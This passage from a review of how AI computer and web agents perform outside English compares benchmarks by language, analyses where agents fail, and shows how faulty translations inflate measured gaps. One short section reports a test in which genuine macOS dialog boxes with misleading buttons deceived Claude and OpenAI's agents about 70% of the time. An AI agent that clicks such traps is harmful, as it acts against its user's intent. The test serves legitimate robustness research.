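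The pop-ups also changed the language gap. English became Gemini's worst language, and GPT-6 Luna did about as well in Amharic as in English. When most attempts end at a pop-up, the success rate mainly measures whether an agent gets past pop-ups, and language has less effect on it. These results are therefore hardly evidence that the models had become better at Amharic. It is unclear why Gemini got past the pop-ups more often in Bengali than in English. A little reasoning before each click might have helped it in every language.

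In all five languages, the best choice of agent would be Gemini for the clean sites and GPT-6 Luna for the sites with interruptions.

### Training on all five languages

Monjur and colleagues then trained two of the open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma3-12B, with reinforcement learning. For training, they used 15 of the 75 text tasks on each site in all five languages, which gave 450 instances. The other 60 tasks per site gave 1,800 test instances.

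Both models improved in every language, by around 5% overall, and gained more in the other four languages than in English. Even a model that almost never completes an Amharic task can learn something from its attempts, because the reward is for single actions rather than finished tasks.

The researchers take the larger gains as a sign that training improved the models' understanding of the languages, and that part of the gap comes from too little exposure to them. That may be right, but the gains could have other causes. Both models started with lower scores outside English, so they had more room to improve. They also practised on the same six sites they were tested on, and knowing where to find a site's order form helps in any language.

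This experiment also cannot show what English-only training does. Each model practised in all five languages together, so its progress in Hindi could have come from the Hindi examples, the English ones or both. A test of English-only training would train a second copy of each model on the same 90 tasks in English alone, with the same number of updates, and compare the two copies on the Hindi test. If the English-trained copy gained nearly as much, most of the benefit would have transferred from English. The matched sites would suit this test well.

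### A desktop in five languages

*macOSWorld* changes the language of a whole computer, including menus, settings and document templates. Yang and colleagues wrote 202 tasks for Apple computers, 171 of which are available in all five languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Russian. They deliberately included little web browsing, so the results are relevant to web agents mainly because both kinds of agents work from screenshots in much the same way.

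Some of the six agents are more specialized than a general model with a prompt. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are products for operating computers, and UI-TARS and ShowUI are small open models trained specifically on interfaces. The table shows success on the 171 shared tasks when the request and the interface are in the same language.

| Agent | English | Russian | Chinese | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
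| Claude computer use (3.7 Sonnet) | 44.4% | 40.9% | 31.6% | 36.8% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI computer-using agent | 33.3% | 39.2% | 33.3% | 35.1% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.8% | 15.8% | 19.9% | 18.1% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 2.9% | 6.4% | 5.3% | 2.9% |
| UI-TARS 7B | 5.3% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| ShowUI 2B | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Average | 19.3% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 16.3% | 13.7% |

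The averages are calculated from the agents' individual scores. Yang and colleagues' own summary gives 17.2% for Chinese and 15.8% for Japanese. The 28.8% relative loss in Arabic is an average over very different agents. Claude lost 12.8 points in Arabic and OpenAI's agent lost 5.2, while ShowUI scored close to zero to begin with.

OpenAI's agent did better in Russian and Japanese than in English. Its lead in Russian was only 10 tasks out of 171 in a single run, which is too little evidence to conclude that it is better in Russian than in English. But the result does make it unlikely that the agent is much worse in Russian.

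With this agent, the researchers also tried English requests on interfaces in the other four languages.

| Interface language | Request in English | Request in the interface language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Russian | 32.2% | 39.2% |
| Japanese | 31.0% | 35.1% |
| Chinese | 29.8% | 33.3% |
| Arabic | 22.8% | 28.1% |

In the middle column, only the interface language changes, and the agent scores 10.5 points lower when it is Arabic. Writing the request in Arabic too recovers half of that loss. Each of these differences is only 6 to 12 tasks, but all four point in the same direction. They suggest that the agent's trouble in Arabic came from the interface rather than from understanding the user, and that translating between the languages of the request and the interface made it worse. People who can write in the interface's language would probably get better results by using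 it than by switching to English.

Most of the performance drop for OpenAI's agent in Arabic came from system tasks, such as changing settings. The agent completed 12 of 29 on the English interface and 4 on the Arabic one, whether the request was in Arabic or English. In one of these tasks, it never managed to open the settings. Arabic interfaces put controls on the opposite side of the screen, and Claude sometimes clicked where a control would have been in a left-to-right layout.

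GPT-4o did much better when software drew numbered marks on the items on the screen, so that it could name a mark instead of estimating coordinates. Its success rate rose from 8.8% to 19.9% in English, from 2.9% to 14.0% in Russian and from 2.9% to 7.0% in Arabic. The gap between English and Arabic grew from 5.9 to 12.9 percentage points, but the Arabic rate remained about two thirds lower than the English rate.

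Yang and colleagues also tested whether dialog boxes could deceive the agents. In each of 29 tasks, a genuine macOS dialog box appears with one safe button and one or more misleading ones. Claude clicked a misleading button 72.4% of the time and OpenAI's agent 69.0%. GPT-4o never did, but only because it failed to deal with any of the dialog boxes. This part of the benchmark is only in English, so it doesn't show whether an agent is easier to deceive in Arabic or Chinese.

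All of these agents are now old. *OS-Omni* (2026) tests newer ones on different tasks across several operating systems. Claude Opus 5.5 averages 68.5% and GPT-6 Astra 66.1%, compared with 77.3% for people. On macOS, the best model is 25.6 points behind people. The low scores from 2025 are therefore weak evidence of what agents can do today, but the newer averages don't show whether the Arabic gap has narrowed.

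### French, German and Spanish pages

*WebMMU* (2025) covers three widely used European languages besides English, but it tests understanding of web pages rather than browsing. A model answers questions about screenshots of real pages and cannot interact with them. Some of the 6,102 questions require multi-step reasoning, such as adding up the prices of all the cameras in a table. Others ask how to do something on the page, and the model has to give the position of the right button or link. A third group asks about the general content of the page.

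The table gives accuracy on the first two types for three of the larger models.

| Model | Type of question | English | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Reasoning | 68.2% | 55.5% | 46.4% | 66.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | Action | 4.9% | 12.3% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Reasoning | 48.1% | 48.2% | 34.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Action | 2.9% | 14.6% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
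| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Reasoning | 43.4% | 36.8% | 31.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Action | 37.1% | 36.5% | 28.7% | 41.4% |

Claude scored five times as high at finding buttons in Spanish as in English, probably because the questions differed rather than because it is that much better in Spanish. Annotators wrote separate questions about separate pages in each language, so the English set may have smaller buttons or more awkward layouts. The same problem affects the reasoning scores. They are poor in German, and Claude's are excellent in Spanish, but the German questions may have required harder arithmetic. *WebMMU* can show that a model makes many mistakes on German pages, but not how many fewer it would make on the same pages in English.

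A more informative comparison in the benchmark is between Qwen2-VL-7B and UI-TARS-7B, which ByteDance made by training Qwen2-VL-7B further on interface tasks. Both models answered the same questions. On reasoning, UI-TARS scores 2.0 points below Qwen2-VL-7B in English (17.3% against 19.3%), but 5.3 points below it in Spanish, 5.5 in French and 9.8 in German. One would expect this pattern if training as an agent had reduced some ability in languages that the training neglected. The evidence is thin, however, because UI-TARS did slightly better than Qwen2-VL-7B on questions about general content in French and German, and its training was not only in English.

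### More capable agents in 2026

The best recent evidence on stronger models comes from simulated phone apps rather than websites. For *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated tasks in which an agent uses tools to work with a fictional person's e-mail, calendar and other apps. They tested seven agents in English and ten other languages: Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. An agent passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

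| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 | 14% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 | 18% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 | 14% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 | 33% |

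Every agent did worse outside English, but errors in the test itself account for part of these gaps. For Claude, the researchers attribute 55% of the gap to the model and the rest to faulty translation or grading.

Claude's gap is 9.1 points if one success in three attempts is enough, 14.0 on a single attempt, and 17.5 if all three attempts have to succeed. Claude can often do the task in the other language, but less dependably. Someone who asks an agent to send an e-mail or move a meeting usually wants it to work the first time, so the 14.0-point gap is closer to what a user would experience than the 9.1-point gap.

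More reasoning doesn't seem to close the gap. In a smaller experiment on phone tasks, with one model and three languages, Caciolai and colleagues found that the gap hardly shrank at the highest reasoning effort they tried. This makes it less likely that the gaps in *LoWAgent* are just a result of its low reasoning settings, although the experiment is too narrow to rule that out.

The researchers also report that the gap between English and the other languages doesn't close as models grow. It widened from 8.1 to 12.7 percentage points between the weakest and the strongest of four Qwen3.5 models. But the strongest model also succeeded far more often in English, at about 32% against 18% for the weakest, as calculated from the published averages. The relative loss therefore fell from about 45% to 40%. Success rates in English and the other languages rose roughly in proportion with scale, so larger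 models serve speakers of the other languages better than smaller ones do, but still much less well than they serve English speakers.

Web search adds another difficulty, since the answer may exist only on pages in a language the user doesn't speak. *CocoonBench* (2026) tests this with ten combinations of model and agent software. To search successfully, an agent needs more than the ability to read several languages. It also has to notice that it needs sources in another language, choose which language to try, and connect what it finds to the question. The agents often didn't search in the necessary language, or did but failed to assemble the evidence.

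*GTA* (2026) reports that two agents succeeded less often on non-English websites than on English ones, but the sites were not translations of each other.

### Language, script and model strength

Agents generally have the least trouble with widely used European languages. Caciolai and colleagues found the largest losses in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. In *τ-Multilingual*, Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues (2026) report that agents that talk on the telephone scored within 3.2 points of their English results in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, but were 8.4 points behind in Mandarin and 14.7 in Korean.

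The amount of training text can't explain this order by itself. Chinese and Japanese surely have more text online than Indonesian or Turkish, yet the phone-app agents had more trouble with Chinese and Japanese. Script may be part of the reason. Hindi and Urdu allow a rough test of this, because they are very similar in everyday speech but use different scripts. On *LoWAgent*, seven of the eight models did worse in Urdu than in Hindi, by 3 points on average. Hindi's good result on the telephone, where the customer speaks instead of writing, also fits this explanation. However, there is less Urdu than Hindi text to learn from, and the two languages differ in formal vocabulary, so script may not explain the whole gap.

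Performance also depends on how much of the environment is in the other language. *SEATauBench* (2026) tests agents that use tools in five Southeast Asian languages, first with only the conversation translated and then with more and more of the tools and background information. Success generally fell as more was translated. A Bengali website is closest to the most heavily translated tests, because almost everything an agent reads there is in Bengali.

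The difference between strong and weak models is greatest in Amharic, which has an unusual script and little training text. On the matched sites, the three closed models lost 8% to 19% of their successes in Amharic, while the five open models lost 35% to 84%. The three closed models also had the smallest relative losses in Caciolai and colleagues' test.

Success in English is a poor guide to which model performs best in another language. Llama-3.1-8B completes 40.9% of the tasks in English and Gemma3-12B completes 45.1%, but in Amharic Llama completes 6.4% and Gemma 29.3%. Newer models aren't always better. GPT-6 Luna is less than 2 points behind its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, in English, but 8 points behind it in Urdu.

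Small open models are attractive for training a web agent cheaply, but on these tests their scores fell the most outside English. Microsoft's Fara1.5-4B is smaller than most open models in the table. Its base model, Qwen3.5-4B, is much newer than Llama-3.1-8B and, according to its developer, covers many languages, so Fara1.5-4B could do much better than Llama in Amharic. However, its score of 57.3% on English websites is no reason to assume that it would.

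## At which step do agents fail in another language?

In another language, agents can fail at any step from reading the page to checking the result, and the weakest step depends on the model. Small models often can't read a script such as Thai well enough to tell which button they need. The strongest models usually can, but they run many searches that find nothing. None of the studies of these steps varied the language of fine-tuning.

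### Reading the text

An agent that works from screenshots has to recognise the words before it can act on them. *Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill by itself on ten models that accept images. Each model had to copy out 20 lines of unrelated words, in type that shrank from size 40 to size 2. The score was 40 minus the size of the first line with a mistake.

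On average, GPT-5 made its first mistake at about size 7 in English, 16 in Russian, 29 in Chinese, 37 in Arabic and 38 in Thai, where a larger size means an earlier mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, but it also made its first mistake far earlier in Thai (size 30) than in English (size 5). The scoring is harsh, since a single mistake in the top line gives a score of zero.

The amount of training material in each script probably explains this order better than the script's complexity does. By one measure of stroke density, Chinese characters are more than three times as complex as Arabic letters, yet all ten models read Chinese better than Arabic.

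A model can read words on a real page more easily than unrelated words because it can guess from context. GPT-5 copied the right button label from a web page 88% of the time in Arabic and 93.5% in Thai. An agent might therefore read menus reliably but still misread a surname or a street name, where context helps much less.

To find out how much of the language gap comes from reading, Gao and colleagues put college-level multiple-choice questions into images in ten languages, then repeated the test with each question also supplied as text. The score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, rose from 34.9% to 41.8%. Its scores also varied much less between languages, with their standard deviation divided by their mean falling from 0.22 to 0.04. For GPT-5, this measure fell from 0.04 to 0.01. So most of the variation between languages on this test came from reading the image rather than answering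 the question. An agent that receives page code or an accessibility tree would avoid much of this problem.

### Finding the element

After an agent decides which button to click, it has to find that button on the screen. Gao and colleagues tested this with MGUI, a set of 100 page templates for services such as flight booking and online banking. They rendered each page in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Vietnamese, Russian, Hungarian, Serbian, Czech and Arabic, with every element in the same place. Each page has two instructions that describe a goal without naming the button. In one instruction, a user who is emigrating wants to book only the outbound flight, so the model has to find the one-way ticket option.

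The model did each task in two ways from the same screenshot and instruction. It gave the coordinates of a click, which had to land inside the right element, and separately wrote out the element's visible text. A model that names the right button but misses it when clicking has understood the page and failed at the coordinates, while one that fails at both probably couldn't read the page or didn't understand the instruction.

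GPT-5's main problem was clicking precisely, whatever the language. On average, it named the correct text in 94.04% of cases but clicked correctly in only 10.56%, so in at least 83% of cases it named the right element and then missed it. Its median miss was about 33 pixels from the edge of the element, on a screen 1,280 pixels wide. Its click score was only 17.5% even in English, so its 10% score in Thai doesn't by itself show that it can't read Thai.

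The table shows both scores for six of the models in four of the languages.

| Model | Named: English | Named: Chinese | Named: Arabic | Named: Thai | Clicked: English | Clicked: Chinese | Clicked: Arabic | Clicked: Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 98.5% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 95.0% | 88.0% | 93.5% | 17.5% | 6.5% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
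| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 94.5% | 96.0% | 79.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 88.5% | 89.5% | 64.0% | 66.0% | 67.5% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 92.0% | 92.5% | 27.0% | 35.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 46.5% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 94.0% | 93.5% | 55.0% | 38.5% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 63.5% | 54.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no language gap on either version. GLM-4.5V and the small Qwen model clicked about as well as Gemini in English but did far worse in Arabic and Thai, where they also failed to name the text. They probably clicked worse in those languages because they had trouble reading the text.

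In Arabic, GLM-4.5V clicked the right element more often than it named it correctly. It may have recognised some elements by their icons or position, or made small mistakes when copying their labels. An agent can therefore sometimes click the right element on a page that it reads badly.

Llama-4-Maverick, by contrast, named the right text as often in Chinese as in English, but its click score fell from 67.5% to 30.0%. The pattern was the same in Russian, where it named the right text 88.0% of the time but had a click score of 39.5%. Poor reading can't explain these drops, and the cause is unclear.

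A training experiment also supports the link between reading and clicking. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to copy text in several languages from artificial images, rewarding it for accuracy and for keeping its reasoning at a sensible length. The training included no clicking, yet the model's click score rose from 54.0% to 64.5% in Thai and from 63.5% to 66.5% in Arabic, while in English it stayed at 87.5%. When the researchers rewarded accuracy alone, the model learned to read almost as well but stopped reasoning before it answered. Its average click score over the ten languages then fell from 78.3% to 68.5%, so working out which button an indirect instruction refers to evidently takes reasoning as well as reading.

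MGUI's Arabic pages keep the English positions, so they can't reveal the wrong-side clicks that Yang and colleagues saw on an Arabic Mac.

### Planning the next action

To plan an action, an agent needs to know what the controls do and which steps lead to the user's goal. *MPR-GUI*, published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics in July 2026, tests abilities like these separately. It has 12,936 multiple-choice questions about phone screens in English, Chinese, French, Russian, Japanese and Thai. A Thai question and its English version show the same screen, except for the language.

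The table gives the average accuracy of seven models on the eight types of question, calculated from the published scores. The gaps are calculated from the unrounded averages.

| What the model has to work out | English | Average of five other languages | Gap in points | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a control does | 77.0% | 67.6% | 9.4 | 63.5% |
| How to operate a control | 89.8% | 81.4% | 8.3 | 75.6% |
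| What an action will change | 78.0% | 69.2% | 8.8 | 65.0% |
| Which actions achieve a goal | 83.0% | 75.3% | 7.7 | 68.9% |
| Where an element is on the screen | 73.2% | 63.0% | 10.3 | 56.3% |
| Where an element is relative to another | 70.2% | 57.4% | 12.8 | 49.7% |
| The user's goal, from a long series of screens | 75.4% | 70.1% | 5.4 | 66.3% |
| The user's goal, from a short series of screens | 61.1% | 59.5% | 1.6 | 56.3% |

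*MPR-GUI* classifies the last four types as reasoning and reports larger gaps on reasoning-heavy tasks. The two types about location do have larger gaps, but the two about the user's goal have the smallest in the table. The results for the goal types are also the least reliable, because nearly all their scores are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 questions in each language.

Choosing the right sequence of actions, the step closest to what people usually mean by planning, has a gap of 7.7 points. The gaps for location are larger, so planning doesn't appear to be the step that language affects most. However, five of the seven models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the other two are older Gemini models, so the figures may not apply to the best agents of 2026.

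### Steering the model towards English

*MPR-GUI* tried to narrow these gaps by changing the model's hidden states while the model ran. A hidden state is one layer's representation of a token. The method has five steps, shown here for Japanese.

1. The researchers collect questions that the model answers correctly in English but incorrectly in Japanese, with the same phone screen in both languages.
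2. They run both versions through the model, each with its written reasoning and answer, and record the hidden state of the last token at one layer. Subtracting the Japanese state from the English one gives a difference vector, v = h(English) − h(Japanese).
3. They store each difference vector together with the hidden state for the Japanese question and screenshot alone, so that software can look it up later. Each of the six basic types of question gets ten entries.
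4. When the model receives a new Japanese question, the software finds the stored states most similar to the current state h and averages their difference vectors. Call the average v̄.
5. The software adds a small multiple of this average to the current state and rescales the result to its original length:

h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αv̄) / ‖h + αv̄‖

The strength α was between 0.06 and 0.12. The remaining layers then continue from h′ instead of h. The model's weights don't change.

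The researchers tried this on two open models, each in three languages. In the published version of *MPR-GUI*, the overall score rose by an average of 6.5 percentage points. For the three tests in Thai or Japanese, the average rise was 5.4 points.

These overall scores are hard to reconcile with the scores for each question type. Under the stated weighting, the published scores by type give an average gain of about 4.2 points, and a loss of 1.8 points for the one model tested in Thai. Much of the gain comes from the two question types about the user's goal, where a single question can move the score by 4 points. The average gain on the other six types is 1.8 points.

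Even a small gain is consistent with the models already having part of the skill, and it suggests that changing the middle layers can make that skill easier to use. The best settings were all in layers 12 to 18, but the researchers searched only layers 11 to 18, so we don't know whether an earlier or later layer would work as well.

The gain might also come from pushing the model towards correct answers in general, not only towards English, because each difference vector compares a correct English answer with an incorrect Japanese one. The researchers could check this by comparing correct Japanese answers with incorrect Japanese ones.

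### Writing input

Agents also have to write text, such as search terms and form values, and even the strongest models have trouble with this. *BABELARENA* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models on 699 tasks in 23 languages. The agents order food, plan trips, shop and help customers by calling tools instead of using a browser. The researchers translated the requests, the tool descriptions and most of the background data.

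All five models did worse in the eight low-resource languages (including Tamil, Telugu and Khmer) than in the seven high-resource ones (including English). The drops ranged from 5.7 points for Qwen-3.7-Max to 9.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Kuang and colleagues used another Gemini model to identify the main error in each of 1,600 failed attempts, 400 each in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. About half of the failures were outcome errors, such as a wrong or incomplete answer. Tool-use errors, such as leaving out a necessary call, made up a larger share of failures in Thai and Tamil than in English and Chinese. Tamil also had the most explicit language errors, mainly values that the agent passed to a tool in the wrong language. However, explicit language errors made up only 3% to 5% of each model's failures across the four languages, so most failures were of kinds that could also have happened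 in English.

The effect of language is much clearer in the shopping tasks, where the agent searches a translated product catalogue. The search tool ranks products by the words they share with the query. The table compares the same tasks in English and in the low-resource languages.

| Model | Searches per attempt, English | Searches per attempt, low-resource | Searches with no results, English | Searches with no results, low-resource |
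|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.7 | 10.4 | 9.0% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3 | 30.3 | 17.1% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 19.1 | 6.2% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 4.5 | 14.2 | 6.1% | 66.8% |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 5.4 | 21.9 | 6.7% | 67.2% |

In one Telugu task, Qwen-3.8-Max first searched in English and found nothing. It eventually found the right products with Telugu queries, at its 159th to 161st tool calls. It made 158 searches in all, compared with 5 for the same task in English. This is the same problem as searching a Spanish shop for "blue cotton shirt", except that here the user had written in Telugu. Both attempts succeeded, so a success rate would not show this difference.

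An agent can search in the right language and still struggle to find a product. In a Belarusian task, Claude Opus 4.8 kept rewording its query until a Belarusian phrase found the parka it needed, at its 102nd call. In English, the word "Himalayan" had found it immediately. Many shops' search engines recognise synonyms and different forms of a word, so an agent would probably need fewer attempts there. It could also browse menus and categories when a search failed.

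This test and MGUI both included Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model could name the right button almost as well in Arabic or Thai as in English, but it made nearly five times as many searches in the low-resource languages as in English. The two tests used different languages, but the contrast suggests that a strong model finds it easier to recognise a word on a page than to guess which word a shop has used.

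Local numerals and dates could cause similar trouble, but these benchmarks provide little evidence of it. On the sites that Monjur and colleagues built, many fields accept both local and Western digits, and the grading treats them as equal. Dates use the same international format in every language. The agent also fills in and submits a whole form with one command, so it never needs a Bengali or Amharic keyboard. Kuang and colleagues also left dates unchanged so the tools would keep working.

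### Checking the result

After each action, an agent has to detect whether it worked. Control-flow errors, especially loops in which the agent repeated a step without making progress, made up a larger share of failures in Thai and Tamil than in English and Chinese. An agent in a loop has either not detected that its action failed or not found a better one to try.

An empty list of search results is an unusually clear sign of failure. A wrong choice that looks plausible is harder to catch. In the Bengali shopping attempt from Monjur and colleagues, for example, the agent skipped the price filter.

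In the shopping tasks, the agent has to verify its cart in a separate stage. Between 69% and 94% of the additional tool calls in low-resource languages came before that stage, so most of the added work went into filling the cart rather than checking it. The number of tool calls doesn't measure how accurate the checks were. A more direct test of accuracy would be to show an agent the same finished order in English and Tamil and have it judge whether the order met the user's request.

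### More tokens for the same task

An agent may need many more tokens to take the same steps in another language. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, usually represents a common English word as one token, because much of the text used to build it is English. It often needs several tokens for a word in Tamil or Burmese.

Kuang and colleagues found that, on tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, agents used 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens in low-resource languages as in English. Their output was 1.2 to 1.7 times as long. The number of turns differed less, ranging from 3% fewer to 16% more.

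Attempts in low-resource languages used more input tokens even when they succeeded. In a set of customer-service tasks, the researchers compared pairs of successful attempts with the same number of turns and tool calls, and the low-resource attempts used 1.6 to 3.2 times as many input tokens. The highest figure comes from only 45 pairs.

Developers usually pay by the token, so doubling the tokens roughly doubles the cost. Additional turns can raise it faster still, because an agent typically receives its whole history again at every turn. If the instructions and tool descriptions take F tokens, each turn adds a tokens to the history, and the task takes T turns, then

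total input = TF + aT(T − 1)/2

Suppose an English task starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, adds 1,000 tokens after each turn and takes 10 turns. If the agent processes all the earlier text again at each turn, the total is 95,000 tokens. If the same text takes twice as many tokens in Tamil, the total is 190,000. If the agent also needs 15 turns because its searches fail, the total is 360,000, nearly four times the English figure. In the shopping tasks, agents took 1.1 to 1.7 times as many turns in low-resource languages. Some providers charge less for text that they have already processed, which would reduce the difference in price.

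Longer text also uses up more of the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. If the history takes twice as many tokens, the window holds half as many steps. A developer then has to drop or summarise earlier steps sooner, and the agent may lose something it still needs, such as the user's price limit.

This matters more for web agents that read page code or accessibility trees, which take more tokens, than for agents that read screenshots, where the number of tokens usually depends on the size of the image. Fara1.5-4B would use more tokens for a request in Tamil and for any notes it wrote in Tamil, but not for a screenshot of a Tamil page.

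### Unwanted switches into English

Agents also sometimes switch languages while they work. Kuang and colleagues had a model check whether everything the user could see, except text such as names and codes, stayed in the user's language. A single English sentence made an attempt fail. Depending on the model tested, 89% to 99% of attempts passed in the high-resource languages and 82% to 90% in the low-resource languages.

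The researchers then examined 2,000 attempts that had failed the check and found that 91.2% of the language switches were into English. Many were short announcements before a tool call, such as "Let me check the weather now". In the planning tasks, the agent often wrote an English sentence before a plan in the user's language. These switches may annoy or confuse the user, but they do much less harm than a search in the wrong language.

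The model switched languages most often on the planning tasks, where only 58% to 90% of attempts passed the check. These tasks require English labels such as "Day 1", which the check ignores, but the labels might lead the model to write the surrounding text in English too.

Kuang and colleagues suspect that the English announcements come from the models' training data. We would expect this if the models had supervised fine-tuning on English demonstrations. But the developers haven't published enough about the training to confirm it, and the five models surely learned from other languages too.

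Staying in the user's language is also a poor predictor of whether an agent will finish the task. In the low-resource languages, GPT-5.6 Terra passed the language check most often, at 89.6%, but completed only 36.8% of the tasks. Qwen-3.8-Max passed the check least often, at 81.7%, but completed more of them, 44.7%.

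## How much of the measured gap comes from the test itself?

In one benchmark, correcting errors in the translated tasks removed about 60% of the average gap between English and five other languages. Other tests use different websites or questions in each language, so they can't isolate how much of the drop is due to language. A test can also hide a gap, for example when an agent fails almost every task in English too.

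### A right answer that counts as wrong

GAIA, published in 2023, is a set of English questions that an AI assistant has to answer by searching the web, reading files or calculating. Each question has one short correct answer. *MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) used translation software and a language model to translate 165 of these questions into eleven languages. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) rechecked five of those translations: Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese.

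One question asks for a country's three-letter Olympic code, and the correct answer is CUB, for Cuba. The translation process treated this as the English word "cub" and changed the stored answer to the Arabic word for a lion cub. The grading program ignores spaces, capitals and punctuation but otherwise requires an exact match with the stored answer. An agent that understands the Arabic question and correctly answers "CUB" therefore fails, although the same answer to the English question passes.

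With 165 tasks, this one error adds 0.6 points to the measured gap of any agent that would otherwise have got the question right. An agent that couldn't have answered it anyway loses nothing, so errors of this kind cost strong agents more than weak ones. Let b be the share of tasks that a bad translation makes impossible to pass, and T the success rate the agent would have with correct translations. If the spoiled tasks are neither harder nor easier than the rest, then

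measured gap = S(English) − (1 − b)T = [S(English) − T] + bT

The part in square brackets is the real gap, and bT comes from the test. If 20% of the tasks are spoiled, an agent with a T of 80% loses 16 points and one with a T of 10% loses 2. Faulty translations can therefore make the language gap appear to grow as models improve. This may explain part of the widening gap that Caciolai and colleagues found among Qwen models.

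Leaving an answer in English can be just as harmful as translating it. In a German chess question, the stored answer was still "Rd5", where R stands for rook. A German player would write "Td5", for "Turm", and an agent that did the same would be marked wrong.

Some translation errors make the task easier, which hides a gap. One question that should have been in German was in Italian and included the answer ("Honolulu, Quincy"). One riddle should have been spelled entirely backwards, but the Korean version reversed only the clue.

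### Correcting the translations

Kim and colleagues first used simple programs to check that each question was in the right language, didn't contain its own answer, and still had its numbers and web addresses. They then used language models to judge, with a separate yes or no for each, whether the text was fluent, whether it kept the original meaning, whether the question and answer fitted together, and whether the task suited the culture. A bilingual linguist reviewed every task with these results on screen, and then another linguist and a machine learning researcher checked the first linguist's work.

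The reviewers also changed the country in which some tasks were set. A question about returning bottles on an American road trip became one about a road trip in South Korea, with Korean routes, metric units and a date when the country had a reward scheme for recycling.

They changed 81% of the German tasks and all of the Hindi ones. In the check by Hofman and colleagues, native speakers judged 94.2% of a sample of translations answerable. Both results can be right, because many of the changes only improved the wording, and a question can be answerable even if its stored answer is wrong, as in the Cuba example.

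The table shows success rates before and after the corrections.

| Language | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | 66.7% | 73.9% | 79.4% |
| German | 47.3% → 63.6% | 49.7% → 66.7% | 49.7% → 66.7% |
| Portuguese | 47.3% → 58.2% | 48.5% → 65.5% | 49.1% → 63.0% |
| Korean | 33.3% → 62.4% | 34.6% → 64.8% | 33.3% → 58.8% |
| Hindi | 34.6% → 60.0% | 38.2% → 63.6% | 29.7% → 62.4% |
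| Arabic | 32.1% → 47.3% | 34.6% → 52.1% | 32.1% → 49.1% |

The paper reports that the corrections raised success rates by up to 32.7 percentage points. Claude made this gain in Hindi, where it completed 54 more tasks and more than doubled its success rate. After the corrections, the smallest gap with English was 3.1 percentage points, or five tasks, for GPT-5.4 in German.

The average gap across the 15 combinations of model and language fell by 61%, from 33.7 points to 13.1. Many of the gaps are still substantial. In Arabic, all three models are at least 19 points behind English, and Claude is 30.3 points behind.

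GPT-5.4 has the smallest gap in German because its English score is the lowest of the three. It scored 63.6% on the German tasks, while Gemini and Claude both scored 66.7%. After the corrections, the three models are within about 7 points of each other in every language except English, where they are 12.7 points apart.

Memorisation is one possible reason for the wider spread in English. GAIA's English questions had been available for years, and a model trained on the answers would score too high in English, which would exaggerate the gap between its English and other-language scores. Kim and colleagues mention memorised answers among the flaws their review could miss.

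There are other reasons to treat the 61% as a rough figure. Each agent attempted each task only once. A task about a Korean road trip also differs from one about an American road trip, although the reviewers tried to keep the difficulty equal. And all three researchers work for LILT, a company that sells translation services, so their employer benefits from evidence that cheap translation is misleading. They have published the data and code, so others can check the result. Caciolai and colleagues' work also supports it, since they attributed 45% of Claude's gap on their phone-app tasks to faulty translation or grading.

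Mismatched answers seem to matter more than clumsy wording. Where the linguists had flagged a functional problem, such as an answer that didn't fit its question, correcting the task changed Gemini's result (from wrong to right or the reverse) 67.9% of the time. For tasks with unnatural wording, the figure was 40.6%. Many tasks had several problems at once, and an agent's result can change between runs by chance, so these figures don't measure the effect of each kind of correction. But it is plausible that functional problems matter more, because an agent can usually understand an awkward sentence but can't compensate for a wrong answer key.

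### Errors in grading

Professional translators and the programs that read a model's answers also make mistakes. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used set of 250 school maths problems that professionals had translated into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a gap of 17.6 points.

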